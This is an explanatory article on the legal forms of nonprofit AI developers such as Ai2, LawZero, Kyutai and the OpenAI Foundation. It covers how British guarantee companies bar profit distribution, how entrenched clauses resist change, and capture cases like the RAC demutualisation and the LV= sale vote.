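# Legal structures for nonprofit AI developers and how they resist capture

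## Why an AI developer would be a nonprofit, and what can go wrong

A nonprofit AI developer is an organisation that builds artificial intelligence systems, or the datasets and tools used to make them, and has no owners to whom it can pay profits. Such developers are a minority. Google, Meta and Alibaba, for instance, are ordinary for-profit companies. The nonprofits include Ai2 in Seattle, LawZero in Montréal, Kyutai in Paris and the foundation that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Several of their founders feared that people who stood to profit from AI would direct its development badly, and they looked for a legal form that would keep those people from controlling it. A nonprofit form can partly do this, but how well it does depends on details that differ between nonprofits.

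### What makes an organisation a nonprofit

A nonprofit may charge for what it produces and make a profit, but it may not pay that profit to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint, or distribution bar. If a laboratory takes in $50 million in grants and licence fees and spends $40 million, it may save the remaining $10 million or put it towards next year's computers, but it may not give the money to its founders or directors as a dividend. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, explain that the main consequence is that a nonprofit has no shareholders. Its managers may still draw salaries, sometimes very good ones, so an inflated salary is the obvious way round the rule.

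A charity is a nonprofit whose purposes the law recognises as charitable, such as advancing education, and which a public authority supervises. A golf club can be a nonprofit without being a charity. In the United States, people tend to confuse two steps that Hwang and Lund distinguish. An organisation becomes a nonprofit corporation under state law (Virginia's term is "nonstock corporation"), and it gets its exemption from federal tax separately, from the Internal Revenue Service. Some AI developers call themselves "501(c)(3)" organisations, after the section of the tax code that exempts charitable, educational and scientific bodies. An organisation that lost this tax status would still be a nonprofit corporation.

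Power in a nonprofit may lie with two groups, directors and members. Directors run the organisation, and they hire and dismiss its chief executive. Members, if there are any, vote at the general meeting, where they can usually appoint directors and amend the articles, the organisation's constitution. Members need not be owners. In a company limited by guarantee, a common British form for nonprofits, they usually hold no shares and only promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company is wound up. Many nonprofits have no members apart from the directors, so the board chooses its own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, see a potentially severe accountability problem in such boards because no outsider has a vote.

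A nonprofit's articles commit it to a purpose, but the people who control it decide what it actually does. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its purposes because it has no shareholders. But somebody has to interpret those purposes, and somebody has to object when the directors depart from them. A developer could keep "for the benefit of humanity" in its articles for decades while control passed to people who interpreted the phrase very differently from its founders.

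### Hansmann's argument, and why it appealed to AI founders

The leading economic explanation for why people start businesses whose profits they cannot take comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Buyers sometimes cannot check what they are paying for. A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals, and parents paying for a university education may struggle to judge its quality. A for-profit seller can exploit this by skimping on the service, charging the full price and passing the saving to its owners. Buyers who expect this have reason to avoid even honest sellers, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A distribution bar, which forbids a nonprofit from paying out profits to the people who control it, eases the problem. Managers have less reason to cut quality if they cannot pocket the saving as profit, though they may still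 benefit in other ways.

The theory has had critics from early on. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that it fits donors but not customers, and that nonprofits built to serve customers solve a different problem. Hwang and Lund point out that nonprofits control Carlsberg and IKEA, even though buyers can judge the quality of beer and furniture for themselves. They add that college rankings now give parents much of the information that Hansmann assumed they lacked. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, challenges the theory more directly. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and it rejects the usual method of comparing what a nonprofit manager and a for-profit manager would each gain personally by cheating. If this objection is right, it seriously weakens Hansmann's argument,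 which depends on that comparison.

Hwang and Lund offer a replacement theory, in which a purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere. It gives managers a direction, motivates staff, and gives outsiders a standard to which they can hold the organisation. A purpose only works if people believe in it, and they believe in it more readily when the organisation has given up profits for it. The distribution bar therefore matters in this theory too, as evidence of sincerity. Hwang and Lund also think the nonprofit form makes organisations more durable, and cite research on American hospitals by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios. About 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year, and the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower. These figures don't show whether the surviving hospitals give better care.

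AI users, like Hansmann's hospital patients, cannot judge everything that matters about what they are buying. They can tell whether a chatbot has written working code, but not how carefully the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, or whether it ignored a warning to meet a launch date. But bad hospital care harms the patient who paid for it, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on people who never bought anything. McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore describe AI safety as a problem of externalities, the costs that a business imposes on outsiders. They argue that where safety and profit conflict, American corporate law (above all in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated) favours shareholders' returns, even if courts leave managers a good deal of room. A nonprofit has no shareholders to favour. It makes its promise to donors and the public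 more than to customers, so Ellman's objection is weaker here than against Hansmann's general theory.

Founders have given similar reasons themselves. OpenAI's founders thought a 501(c)(3) would let them build AI while "unencumbered by profit incentives", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies' safety practices. LawZero (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set up to develop AI that is safe by design, said it chose the form to insulate itself from market and government pressures. According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, Bengio doubted that commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions. EleutherAI, a research group that began in 2020 as an online chat server for people trying to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, objects to leaving decisions about AI to the employees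 of a few companies that develop it for profit. Its immediate reason for forming an institute in 2023, however, was that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week, as it explained at the time.

The drawback is that large models are expensive to train and a nonprofit cannot sell shares to raise the money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that nonprofits may find it harder to attract the best researchers and might delay the benefits of AI by being too cautious. OpenAI first hoped to fund itself with donations. When these fell short, it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and sold stakes in it to investors. Others have looked for bigger donors. Kyutai (2023) started with gifts from the businessmen Xavier Niel, Rodolphe Saadé and Eric Schmidt. LawZero has a commitment of up to $300 million from the Canadian and German governments.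 Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that it will spend the money on a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

### The main nonprofit developers and their forms

Organisations that call themselves nonprofits on their home pages are often vague about their legal form. Privacy policies are more helpful, because European data protection law requires whoever collects personal data to identify itself. Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* gives its form as a *fondation*, a French foundation. LAION, a German group that publishes open datasets for training AI, gives its full name in its *Privacy Policy* as LAION e.V., which stands for *eingetragener Verein*, a registered association with members. Ai2, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014, describes itself as a 501(c)(3) organisation. In October 2025, OpenAI's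 business became a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit.

| Organisation | Legal form or status | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | US nonprofit institute with 501(c)(3) tax status | Open models, including OLMo and Molmo |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit research institute, incorporated in 2023 | Open models and datasets, and research on how models learn |
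| LAION | German registered association (e.V.) | Open datasets |
| LawZero | Nonprofit organisation based in Montréal | "Scientist AI", a design for systems that predict and explain but do not act |
| Kyutai | French foundation | Open research on general-purpose models |
| OpenAI Foundation | US nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC | Oversees the company behind ChatGPT, and makes grants |

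Among these entries, "registered association" is a legal form, "501(c)(3)" is a tax status, and "nonprofit organisation" is neither. LawZero's launch statement does not name the statute that governs the organisation, and readers cannot tell from it who may vote on LawZero's articles. The list grew in May 2026, when Kyutai and the German research institute ELLIS Tübingen launched KE:SAI, a nonprofit laboratory for AI that acts in the physical world (ELLIS Tübingen, 2026).

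Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not belong in the table. It is a public benefit corporation whose shareholders hope for a return, so it is a for-profit company under the stricter definition, which depends on whether an organisation may pay out its profits. Hwang and Lund count it as a "nonprofit enterprise" because a trust with a public purpose can choose most of its directors.

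### Conversion and capture

Having no shareholders frees a nonprofit from one source of pressure, but it also removes the people with the most reason to monitor the managers, since shareholders have their own money at stake. In the US, the state attorney general is the official monitor of nonprofits, but Hwang and Lund observe that the attorney general's office generally lacks the resources and the incentive to look closely.

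Two things can then go wrong. Conversion turns a nonprofit, or the business it controls, into one run for investors. Capture happens when real control passes to people whose interests differ from the nonprofit's purpose, whether or not anyone breaks the law. Either can happen without the other. A board might convert its nonprofit openly and at a fair price because it sincerely believes the mission needs more capital than donors will give, which would be conversion without capture. Capture can also be complete before anyone changes the nonprofit's articles.

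People who want to divert a nonprofit from its purpose can change its rules, take the seats of the directors or members who apply them, or gain leverage over whoever holds those seats.

A company can change its rules quickly if nothing protects them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was never a nonprofit, but in April 2023 it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it quietly amended the charter again and dropped that status. The change left a document behind, but the public took more than a year to notice. A year after the change, according to the Future of Life Institute, the company was still telling a court that it was a benefit corporation. OpenAI publicly proposed in December 2024 to release its business from its nonprofit's control. Opponents had time to appeal to the attorneys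 general of California and Delaware, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

Control of a nonprofit's board can change hands without any amendment to its governing documents. If a five-person board chooses its own successors by majority vote, three directors might leave over a few years and each be replaced by somebody friendlier to a commercial partner. Those replacements then form a majority. Where members elect the directors, the same shift can happen through the admission of new members who vote for such candidates.

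A group with leverage can influence a nonprofit's directors without replacing them, at least at first. It has leverage if it can withhold something the nonprofit needs, such as money, computing power or skilled staff. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and one of its suppliers, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board, and their replacements came largely from government and the technology industry. The stated mission did not change. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders but not against superstakeholders.

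Whether that was capture is debatable, since some would say that the staff corrected a board that had made a bad mistake. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who are broadly sympathetic to nonprofit control, concede that an insulated board is hard to hold to account if it strays from its mission through self-dealing, incompetence or a misguided idea of what the mission is. Insulation protects good and bad boards alike, so lawyers who draft these structures have to decide whether they are more worried about exposing a good board to pressure or protecting a bad one from it.

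Leverage can also build up without a crisis. In its launch statement, LawZero referred to insulation from both market and government pressures. On its home page, it now thanks "government partners" alongside its donors and claims insulation from market pressures only. The shorter wording may only be an editorial cut, and taking public money is not capture, but a funder as large as a government has leverage even if it never uses it. When LawZero (2026) announced its first board and advisory council, it made them responsible for both keeping the organisation to its mission and overseeing its fundraising. This means that the people responsible for finding large donors may one day have to refuse one.

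A well-written purpose clause reveals very little about what a developer's nonprofit status is worth. That depends more on where the money may go, including after a sale or winding-up; who may change the rules, and whose consent they need; and who can enforce the rules when the directors would rather not follow them.

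## How a company limited by guarantee bars the distribution of profit

A British nonprofit that wants to own property, hire staff and sign contracts in its own name often registers as a company limited by guarantee. In most respects this is an ordinary company, with directors, annual accounts and an entry on the public register. It usually has no shares, but it can still pay its profits to insiders unless a few clauses in its articles forbid it, and the law does not require every guarantee company to include them.

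### The guarantee, the members and the board

The UK government's template articles, in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, apply by default to a new company that does not write its own. Under the template for guarantee companies, each member promises to pay up to £1 towards the company's debts if it winds up during their membership or within a year after they leave. If a company with five members collapses owing £2 million more than it has, the members pay £5 between them and the creditors lose the rest. Shareholders' losses are similarly limited to what they agreed to pay for their shares, but that money buys them part of the company, whereas a guarantee gives a member no share in it.

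At the general meeting, members can appoint directors by a simple majority. They can also order the directors to do something, or to stop doing it, by a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast. Otherwise the directors manage the business. Under the template, nobody can become a member without the directors' approval, and the directors can appoint further directors without asking the members.

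The articles of the Optimum Population Trust (2020), a charity concerned with human population size, make its trustees (charity law's name for the directors) the only members. They each guarantee £50 instead of £1. The same people attend its general meetings and its board meetings, so the members cannot act as a check on the directors.

### What the absence of shares does, and what it leaves open

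The government's template for share companies has a part on shares and dividends, including how the company declares a dividend and how a shareholder transfers shares. The guarantee template has no such part. A member may resign on seven days' notice, but membership is not transferable and ends at death. Members therefore have nothing to sell or leave to their children, and no shareholding from which to calculate a dividend.

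Hostile takeovers are impossible for the same reason. A bidder for a share company can bypass the directors, offer the shareholders a good price, and replace the board once it holds most of the votes. In a guarantee company that follows the template, the bidder would have to persuade the directors to admit it as a member or sell it the business.

The template for a company limited by guarantee does not bar the company from paying its members, and it states no purpose on which the company must spend its income. Directors may set their own pay, in any form. Five engineers could register a guarantee company on these terms, license an AI model to customers and share out the profits every year. The legal form does not imply a public purpose either. The Glass and Glazing Federation, a trade body for window companies, is a guarantee company. Its objects, quoted in the High Court judgment *GGF Fund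 Limited v Anglian Windows Limited & Anor* (2025), include carrying on business "as a general commercial company".

### Following £10 million through the articles

A fictional developer, Oakmere AI, illustrates how the clauses that bar distribution work. Oakmere is a guarantee company with five members. It charges for access to its models and ends the year with a surplus of £10 million. It has copied most of its articles from the Optimum Population Trust, whose clauses on money are fairly detailed, and replaced the charity's purposes with its own.

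The objects clause sets those purposes. Oakmere's object is to research methods of making AI safe and to publish the results. Its directors may spend the £10 million on computers, researchers or a public library of test results, but not on a football club, even a worthy one. Narrower objects make the other limits in the articles more effective, because those limits all refer to the objects. If Oakmere had copied the Glass and Glazing Federation's objects, almost any business expense would count as advancing them.

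The income clause requires Oakmere to apply its income and property "solely towards the promotion of the Objects". Oakmere does not have to spend the money at once. The Optimum Population Trust, for example, may set aside reserves under a written policy, and may invest its funds on the same conditions as the trustees of a trust. Oakmere could keep £6 million for next year's computing bills and grant £2 million to a university for safety research. Any return on its investments would also be income, so the same clause would apply.

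When the trust raises funds, it may not undertake "any substantial permanent trading activity", a provision that would not suit Oakmere. A developer funded by subscriptions would have to drop or qualify this wording. If it were a charity, it would also need advice on whether selling access to a model advances its objects or only funds them.

The articles also bar Oakmere from paying its members any of its income or property, directly or indirectly, as a dividend, as a bonus or "otherwise by way of profit". Oakmere therefore could not split the £10 million equally among its members, at £2 million each. Nor could it sell a member £3 million worth of computers for £1 million, because that would indirectly give the member £2 million.

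Some payments to members are lawful because the company receives something in return. A member who does not sit on the board may receive reasonable pay for work, reasonable rent for premises, and interest on a loan at no more than a bank's minimum lending rate. If that rate is 5% and a member lends Oakmere £4 million, the member may collect up to £200,000 a year. At 15%, the interest would be £600,000, of which £400,000 would be a breach.

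Board members face tighter rules, since they would otherwise be approving payments to themselves. The trust's articles extend these rules to board members' close relatives, business partners and companies that they control. Board members may receive reasonable pay for services, but no more than half of them may benefit from this permission in any financial year. Most other deals with the charity need the written approval of the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Companies in which a board member owns no more than 1% are exempt. Oakmere could therefore buy chips from Nvidia even if one of its directors held a few Nvidia shares in a pension.

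The ban on dividends covers only members, which makes pay to employees a weak point. If Oakmere paid most of its £10 million as bonuses to engineers who were not members, an objector would have to rely on the income clause and on the charity's rule that it may employ such staff "as are necessary". The directors would answer that good researchers are expensive and that the mission depends on them. Excessive pay is hard to police because the directors might well be right.

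Finally, the winding-up clause stops members from sharing the company's assets when it closes. If Oakmere closed with £10 million in the bank and £3 million of debts, it would pay its creditors and transfer the remaining £7 million to another organisation with similar objects. Without this clause, members could get around the ban on dividends by letting the surplus build up for twenty years, then closing the company and sharing what was left.

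### The right to drop "Limited"

British law encourages these clauses with a small privilege, an exemption from the rule that limited companies must normally end their names with "Limited" or a permitted alternative. Section 60 of the Companies Act exempts any private company that is a charity, companies that meet conditions in government regulations, and older companies that already had an exemption when the current rules took effect.

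Section 62 of the Companies Act 2006 sets the conditions under which older guarantee companies may leave "limited" out of their names. The company's objects must be the promotion of commerce, art, science, education, religion, charity or a profession. Its articles must require it to apply its income to those objects, forbid dividends to members, and send any assets left when it is wound up to a body with similar or charitable objects. Section 61 preserves the exemption for some older companies with shares. Newer guarantee companies rely on the regulations, whose text under the heading *Company Names* is nearly the same but also forbids any return of capital to members.

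The conditions confirm that the guarantee form does not bar distribution by itself, since Parliament would otherwise have had no reason to require a separate ban on dividends. They are also looser than they may appear. A developer would not need a charitable purpose to qualify, because "commerce" is on the list of objects. Under section 62, the body that inherits the assets may also be a member of the company, as long as its objects fit.

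The exemption is a modest safeguard. Under section 63 of the Companies Act 2006, an older company that uses its exemption commits an offence if it amends its articles so that they no longer meet the conditions, and so does every officer responsible. The minister can also order a company that has stopped qualifying to change its name, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, but adding "Limited" would not recover money the members had already taken. A stronger check used to apply to many companies with an exemption under the 1948 Act, which had to include a provision against changing their constitutions without the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The 2006 Act released them from this requirement, which the official notes describe as an administrative burden.

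A guarantee company without "Limited" in its name should therefore bar distributions to its members. A company with "Limited" in its name may also bar them, because a company that qualifies for the exemption from using the word need not take it. Anyone who wants to know whether a developer can pay its members has to read its articles.

### Tate and Stadler's proposal

In late 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler proposed in an article for Warwick Business School that AI companies consider becoming companies limited by guarantee. Stadler is a professor of strategy at the school. Tate was chief executive of the Numerical Algorithms Group (NAG), which sells mathematical software and is itself limited by guarantee.

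Tate and Stadler wrote that a large shareholder in an ordinary company can push it to pursue returns. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits at 100 times their stake, but in their view this had not kept Microsoft out of its governance. They viewed B Corps, which the nonprofit B Lab certifies as responsible, more favourably, but thought that certification depended too much on B Lab's biases and on each company's commitment. A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders, and they argued that outsiders could manipulate it "only through the membership", whose powers they considered limited and diluted. They called the remaining risk small, and suggested reducing it further by admitting only people with some knowledge of governance or a record of community or nonprofit work.

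Their examples were Bupa, the medical insurer, and the n2 Group, which NAG had just set up. Bupa shows that the form can support a well-known commercial business. They made a bolder claim about NAG, saying that banks, aerospace companies and nuclear fusion researchers had trusted its calculations for decades partly because its legal form kept it independent. But they did not compare NAG with any rival that had shareholders. Customers can also test a numerical routine against known answers, which makes NAG's software easier to trust than a developer's private assurance that it has checked a model for dangerous abilities.

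Tate, one of the proposal's authors, had a professional stake in the argument. That same November, NAG (2023) had announced that the n2 Group would buy established technology companies and reinvest their profits, with Tate as chief executive and no outside investors. This does not make the proposal wrong, and it means that Tate knew the form first-hand.

NAG, incorporated in 1976, is still a private company limited by guarantee without share capital, according to its official register entry, Companies House's *Numerical Algorithms Group Limited (The)*. Endole's *Numerical Algorithms Group Limited (The)*, a commercial copy of the register from January 2026, gives the same description and lists Tate as a director. In the year to March 2024, NAG had 64 employees and a turnover of about £10 million, and its net assets rose by £2.1 million to £17.6 million. So a guarantee company can trade successfully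 and build up capital without shareholders, at least on this scale. LawZero has been promised up to $300 million in government money, many times NAG's annual turnover.

A guarantee company can also have a parent, because one company can control another without owning shares in it, for instance by holding all the votes at its general meeting. The n2 Group (2024) described itself as NAG's parent company when it bought the financial technology company STAC, and Endole lists a single controller for NAG and no shareholders. Anyone hoping to influence NAG through its membership would presumably now start with the n2 Group.

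### Whether influence comes only through the membership

As Tate and Stadler point out, nobody can build up a stake in a guarantee company by buying votes on a market. But under the government's template, the directors decide who becomes a member, so the board can influence the membership as easily as the reverse. Where the trustees are the only members, as at the Optimum Population Trust, an outsider would have to win over the board itself.

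OpenAI is also an awkward example for their argument. The nonprofit at the top of its structure already had no shareholders, and Microsoft's stake was in the business underneath. The staff's threat to leave undid the board's decision, and a guarantee company needs staff and computers just as much. Its one advantage here is that employees would have had less to gain financially from Altman's return, because they would not hold stakes in future profits unless the company created a subsidiary to issue them.

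The membership itself is not such a small risk either. A guarantee company founded in 1897 owned both the Royal Automobile Club (RAC), in London's Pall Mall, and a roadside rescue business. Clause 4 of the company's constitution combined the rules on income, dividends and winding up. It forbade any payment to members by way of profit and, if the company closed, required any surplus to go to a public museum or to institutions connected with engineering or the company's objects. *Peskin & Anor v Anderson & Ors* (2000), a Court of Appeal judgment, sets out these facts, and one of the judges remarked that until March 1998 the members had no reason to think their membership was worth any money.

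That month the chairman wrote to the members proposing to separate the rescue business from the club, and the board stopped admitting new members. In May the board agreed to sell the business to Cendant, an American corporation, for £450 million. The Independent reported that 10,060 members voted for the sale and 32 against. In June the members passed a special resolution deleting clause 4. The following month a judge approved two schemes of arrangement (court-sanctioned reorganisations of a company), which completed the change.

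The old company had no shares, so the schemes also gave its members shares they could sell. A new company became the sole member of the old one, and each former member received a share in the new company's parent. The members kept their club because its assets went to another new company to which they all belonged. Cendant withdrew in February 1999 after the government imposed conditions on competition grounds, but Lex Service, a British company, bought the shares that summer for £437 million. Each member received £34,161.

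Only about 12,000 people benefited. The rescue service had some 6 million customers, whom it also called members. The Independent noted that these customers generated most of the profits but received nothing and had no right to be consulted. The Court of Appeal (2000) explained in a separate case that overseas members of the club also missed out, because they did not belong to the company and could not vote at its meetings.

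The membership was large, and people could normally join only after existing members had proposed and seconded them. Neither its size nor its selectiveness protected clause 4, because nearly everyone with a vote stood to gain from deleting it. Members of an AI developer could gain far more. If Oakmere's business were worth £1 billion, its five members would stand to receive £200 million each. Whether they could copy the RAC would depend on whether Oakmere was either a charity or a community interest company, since the law gives the assets of both more protection than their articles alone provide.

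About 355 people who had left the club too early to be paid brought the lawsuit in *Peskin*. They argued, among other things, that the directors had broken clause 4 by spending company money on plans to get round it. The Court of Appeal rejected this because clause 4 barred payments to members and did not stop the company from paying lawyers to work out how to remove it. The rescue subsidiary had a similar ban on distributions and a further clause stating that nobody could alter the ban. The court held that a scheme of arrangement could lawfully remove that clause too.

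## How entrenched clauses make the limits hard to remove

The RAC's members deleted clause 4 by special resolution, which requires 75% of the votes cast and is normally enough under British law to change a company's articles. Founders who want a bar on distributions to outlast them can set a stricter test for changing it. Lawyers call such a clause an entrenched clause.

### What 75% of the votes means

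The 75% rule applies only to votes cast, so the result can depend on who attends. If all five members of the fictional Oakmere AI vote, deleting its ban on dividends takes four votes (80%), because three would be only 60%. But if two members oppose the deletion and one of them misses the meeting, the other three members have exactly 75% of the votes, which is enough to delete the ban.

In a large company, a small fraction of the members may be enough to change the constitution. In May 2019 the insurer Liverpool Victoria (LV=) asked its members to approve a new constitution under a similar three-quarters rule. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, recorded 93.3% in favour on a turnout of 8.8%, so about 89,000 people decided the matter for 1.1 million members.

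### What section 22 allows

Section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a company entrench chosen clauses in its articles by requiring more than a special resolution to change them, such as a larger majority or a second vote. But all the members together can still change an entrenched clause, whatever the articles require, and so can a court or other authority with power to alter the articles. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a guide by the law firm Myerson, concludes that permanent entrenchment is impossible. If Oakmere's founders wrote "nobody may ever alter this clause", its five members could still alter it if they all agreed.

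Subsection (2) would let a company introduce entrenchment only in its first articles, or later with the agreement of every member. According to Myerson, this subsection is not in force. The government's *Companies Act 2006 (Commencement No. 8, Transitional Provisions and Savings) Order 2008* (2008) would have brought all of section 22 into force on 1 October 2009, but amendments in 2009 held part of it back. In March 2025, the official text still marked the section as only partly in force.

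A company can therefore entrench a clause by special resolution. This helps an existing developer if most of its members want a stronger distribution bar, since one reluctant member cannot block it. It also lets 75% of current voters require a 90% vote for any future change to the clause. A majority friendly to a commercial partner could use the same power to entrench that partner's right to appoint directors.

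Section 23 requires a company to notify the registrar of companies when it adds or removes an entrenchment provision. A donor can quickly check the company's filings to see whether its articles contain one, but would still have to read the articles to learn what it protects.

### Four ways to make a clause harder to change

The simplest device is a higher majority, such as 90%. In a small company, this can amount to unanimity. Four of Oakmere's five members have only 80% of the votes, so a 90% rule gives every member who attends a veto. In a company with three members, the same rule changes nothing, because two votes out of three already fall short of 75%. A higher majority also does little when nearly all the members agree, as at the RAC, where 99.7% of the voters backed the sale of the rescue business.

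A minimum turnout stops a small group from changing the articles when few members vote. Suppose a company has 1,000 members and requires half of them to vote and 75% of the voters to agree. A change then needs at least 375 supporters. Without the turnout rule, 75 would be enough if only 100 members voted. But opponents can sometimes block a change by not voting. If 450 members vote for a change and 60 vote against, turnout is 51% and the change passes. If the 60 don't vote, turnout is 45% and it fails. Founders can avoid this problem by requiring the support of a fixed share of all members, such as 40%, instead of a minimum turnout.

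A waiting period requires members to confirm their decision later, for instance by passing the same resolution twice, a year apart. This gives donors, journalists and public authorities time to object, provided the company has to publish the result of the first vote. When OpenAI announced a plan to free its business from nonprofit control, opponents used the following months to object. A year's delay may also deter a bidder who cannot keep an offer open that long, but it will not stop a majority that is willing to wait.

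The articles can also require somebody's consent. Myerson mentions two versions, the consent of a third party and the consent of a particular class of shareholder. A nonprofit developer has no shareholders, but it could give a veto to a university, a charity or a respected scientist. It matters a great deal whether the holder of the veto is also a member. Section 22 allows "all the members" to change anything, so they can cancel an outsider's veto without asking the outsider. They cannot do this to a special member, because their agreement is not unanimous until that member joins it. (A regulator whose consent is a requirement of statute is in a stronger position than either, since members cannot repeal a statute.)

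### Closing the routes around the protection

If article 40 of Oakmere's articles requires a 90% vote to change the distribution bar, it must also require a 90% vote to change article 40 itself. If 75% were enough to change article 40, four of the five members could delete it and then remove the bar by special resolution.

The rules for admitting members need the same protection. Under the government's template, the directors decide who may join. If three of Oakmere's five members want to remove the bar and two object, the three have 60% of the votes. If the board admitted three new members who agreed with them, they would have six votes out of eight, enough for a special resolution. With 15 new members, they would have 18 votes out of 20, or 90%, enough to change the entrenched clause. The two objectors would then have lost their power to block the change without any amendment to the articles.

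The template lets a simple majority of members appoint directors, so the three members could also elect directors who agree with them, and those directors could then admit the new members. A 60% majority could become a 90% majority within weeks. To prevent this, founders have to entrench the rules for appointing directors and admitting members, along with the distribution bar and the winding-up clause. A requirement for every member's agreement is harder to get around, because new members cannot outvote an objector. But the board could expel the objector, so founders have to protect the rules on expulsion too.

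### Three founders and an independent member

Tarn AI, a smaller fictional developer, has only its three founders as members. It is neither a charity nor a community interest company, so no regulator has to approve changes to its articles. The articles ban distributions, and the founders have used every available device to protect this ban. Changing it requires a unanimous vote of all the members, a second vote a year later, and the written consent of a university that is not a member.

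A technology company then offers £90 million for the business. The bar stays if any founder refuses to change the articles, so the clause protects each founder from the other two. It gives the public no protection if all three agree, because they can then delete the bar, the waiting period and the university's veto on the same afternoon, sell the business and take £30 million each.

Now suppose that before any offer arrives, the founders admit a fourth member, a research charity whose job is to guard the clause. I will call it the guardian.

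Making the guardian a member would achieve little by itself, because the founders would still hold three of the four votes, exactly the 75% needed to pass a special resolution over its objection. The articles therefore have to require the guardian's consent to any change in the entrenched clauses, including those that give it its membership and its veto. "All the members" now includes the guardian, so the founders can no longer remove the bar by agreeing among themselves. The guardian must not stand to receive any of the £90 million, or it would be tempted to remove the bar too.

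Tarn now depends heavily on one organisation, the guardian. A bidder might win over the guardian's trustees, or a donor who pays most of its costs might pressure them. The guardian could also block a sensible change, or ask for something in return for its consent. It might also disappear or resign, which the government's template allows a member to do on seven days' notice. The founders would then again be the only members. A clause forbidding amendments while the guardian's seat was empty would not help, because the three founders could agree to remove that clause too. Two guardians would be safer than one, though either could block a good amendment.

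### The LV= vote of December 2021

The insurer LV= had both a 75% rule and a minimum turnout when its board tried to sell the business in 2021. It was a mutual, so its members were its customers and it had no outside shareholders. *Inquiry into the planned demutualisation of LV=* (Hunt and Willetts, 2021), a critical report for a group of MPs and peers, traces its protective rule to 1999, when people were buying policies from mutuals in the hope of forcing a sale and collecting a windfall, a practice known as carpetbagging.

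By 2021 the protection was in two of the company's articles, according to *Update regarding the future of Liverpool Victoria* (2021), a letter from the Financial Conduct Authority to an MP. Article 14.23 required half the members to vote before LV= could transfer its business to a non-mutual company, and Article 14.24 required 75% of the voters to agree.

The 2019 vote had already weakened this protection. LV= was then a friendly society, a type of mutual with its own statute, and the new constitution turned it into a company limited by guarantee. The board told members that it had no plans to give up mutual status, but the explanatory booklet included an independent expert's view that the new form would allow more options, including schemes of arrangement. The regulator confirmed the conversion that July, and LV= became a guarantee company in 2020. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its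 business to Bain Capital, an American private equity firm, for £530 million.

According to BBC News' *LV= members reject sale to private equity firm Bain Capital*, managers argued that LV= needed investment but, as a mutual, could not raise the money because its debts were capped. LV= (2021) added that using the company's own capital would be unfair, since many savers' policies would mature before the investment paid off. Hunt and Willetts were unconvinced, pointing out that LV= had recently described its capital position as strong. Under the proposed sale, eligible members would receive £100 each, a total of £111 million, and some savers would also get larger payouts when their policies matured.

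The board asked members to vote twice on 10 December 2021, first on a special resolution to approve the sale and then on a scheme of arrangement that would change article 14.23. For a scheme, a court first decides whether the company may call a meeting. The members then vote, and the court holds a second hearing where objectors can speak. If the judge approves the scheme, it binds everyone, including members who voted against it.

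A scheme needs the approval of a majority of the members who vote, and that majority must represent 75% of the votes by value. LV= gave each vote the same value, so approval by 75% of voters would have been enough, however few took part. The board was therefore trying to remove a minimum turnout rule through a vote with no turnout requirement. FCA (2021) did not object. It reasoned that three-quarters of the voters would still have to agree, that opponents could go to court, and that the judge could consider whether enough people had voted. These are real safeguards, but they replace a fixed minimum turnout with a judge's discretion. Martin Shaw, who ran the trade body for mutual insurers, told the parliamentary inquiry that LV= had found a way round its "mutual lock" and that other mutuals were uncomfortable with the precedent.

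The sale failed at the first vote. LV= announced that 119,225 members had voted in favour and 52,561 against, on a turnout of 174,240 out of 1.16 million. The table compares these figures with the 75% rule and with the turnout that article 14.23 would have required.

| Test | Needed | Achieved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the 171,786 valid votes | 128,840 in favour | 119,225 (69.4%) | 9,615 |
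| 50% turnout | 580,000 voters | 174,240 (15%) | 405,760 |
| 75% in favour at the minimum turnout | 435,000 in favour | 119,225 | 315,775 |

The sale would have passed if 9,615 opponents had changed sides. If none had, the board would have needed 38,458 more supporters, or about 4% of the members who did not vote. The vote fell much further short of the turnout requirement, and meeting it would have taken more than three times as many voters.

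So the ordinary 75% rule defeated the sale, while the stricter turnout rule might not have. LV= had told members that if they or the court rejected the scheme, the sale could still go ahead "in an alternative way", subject to the regulators, with each member receiving £60 instead of £100. Article 14.23 covered a transfer of the business to a non-mutual, and the board evidently thought it could complete the deal by another route.

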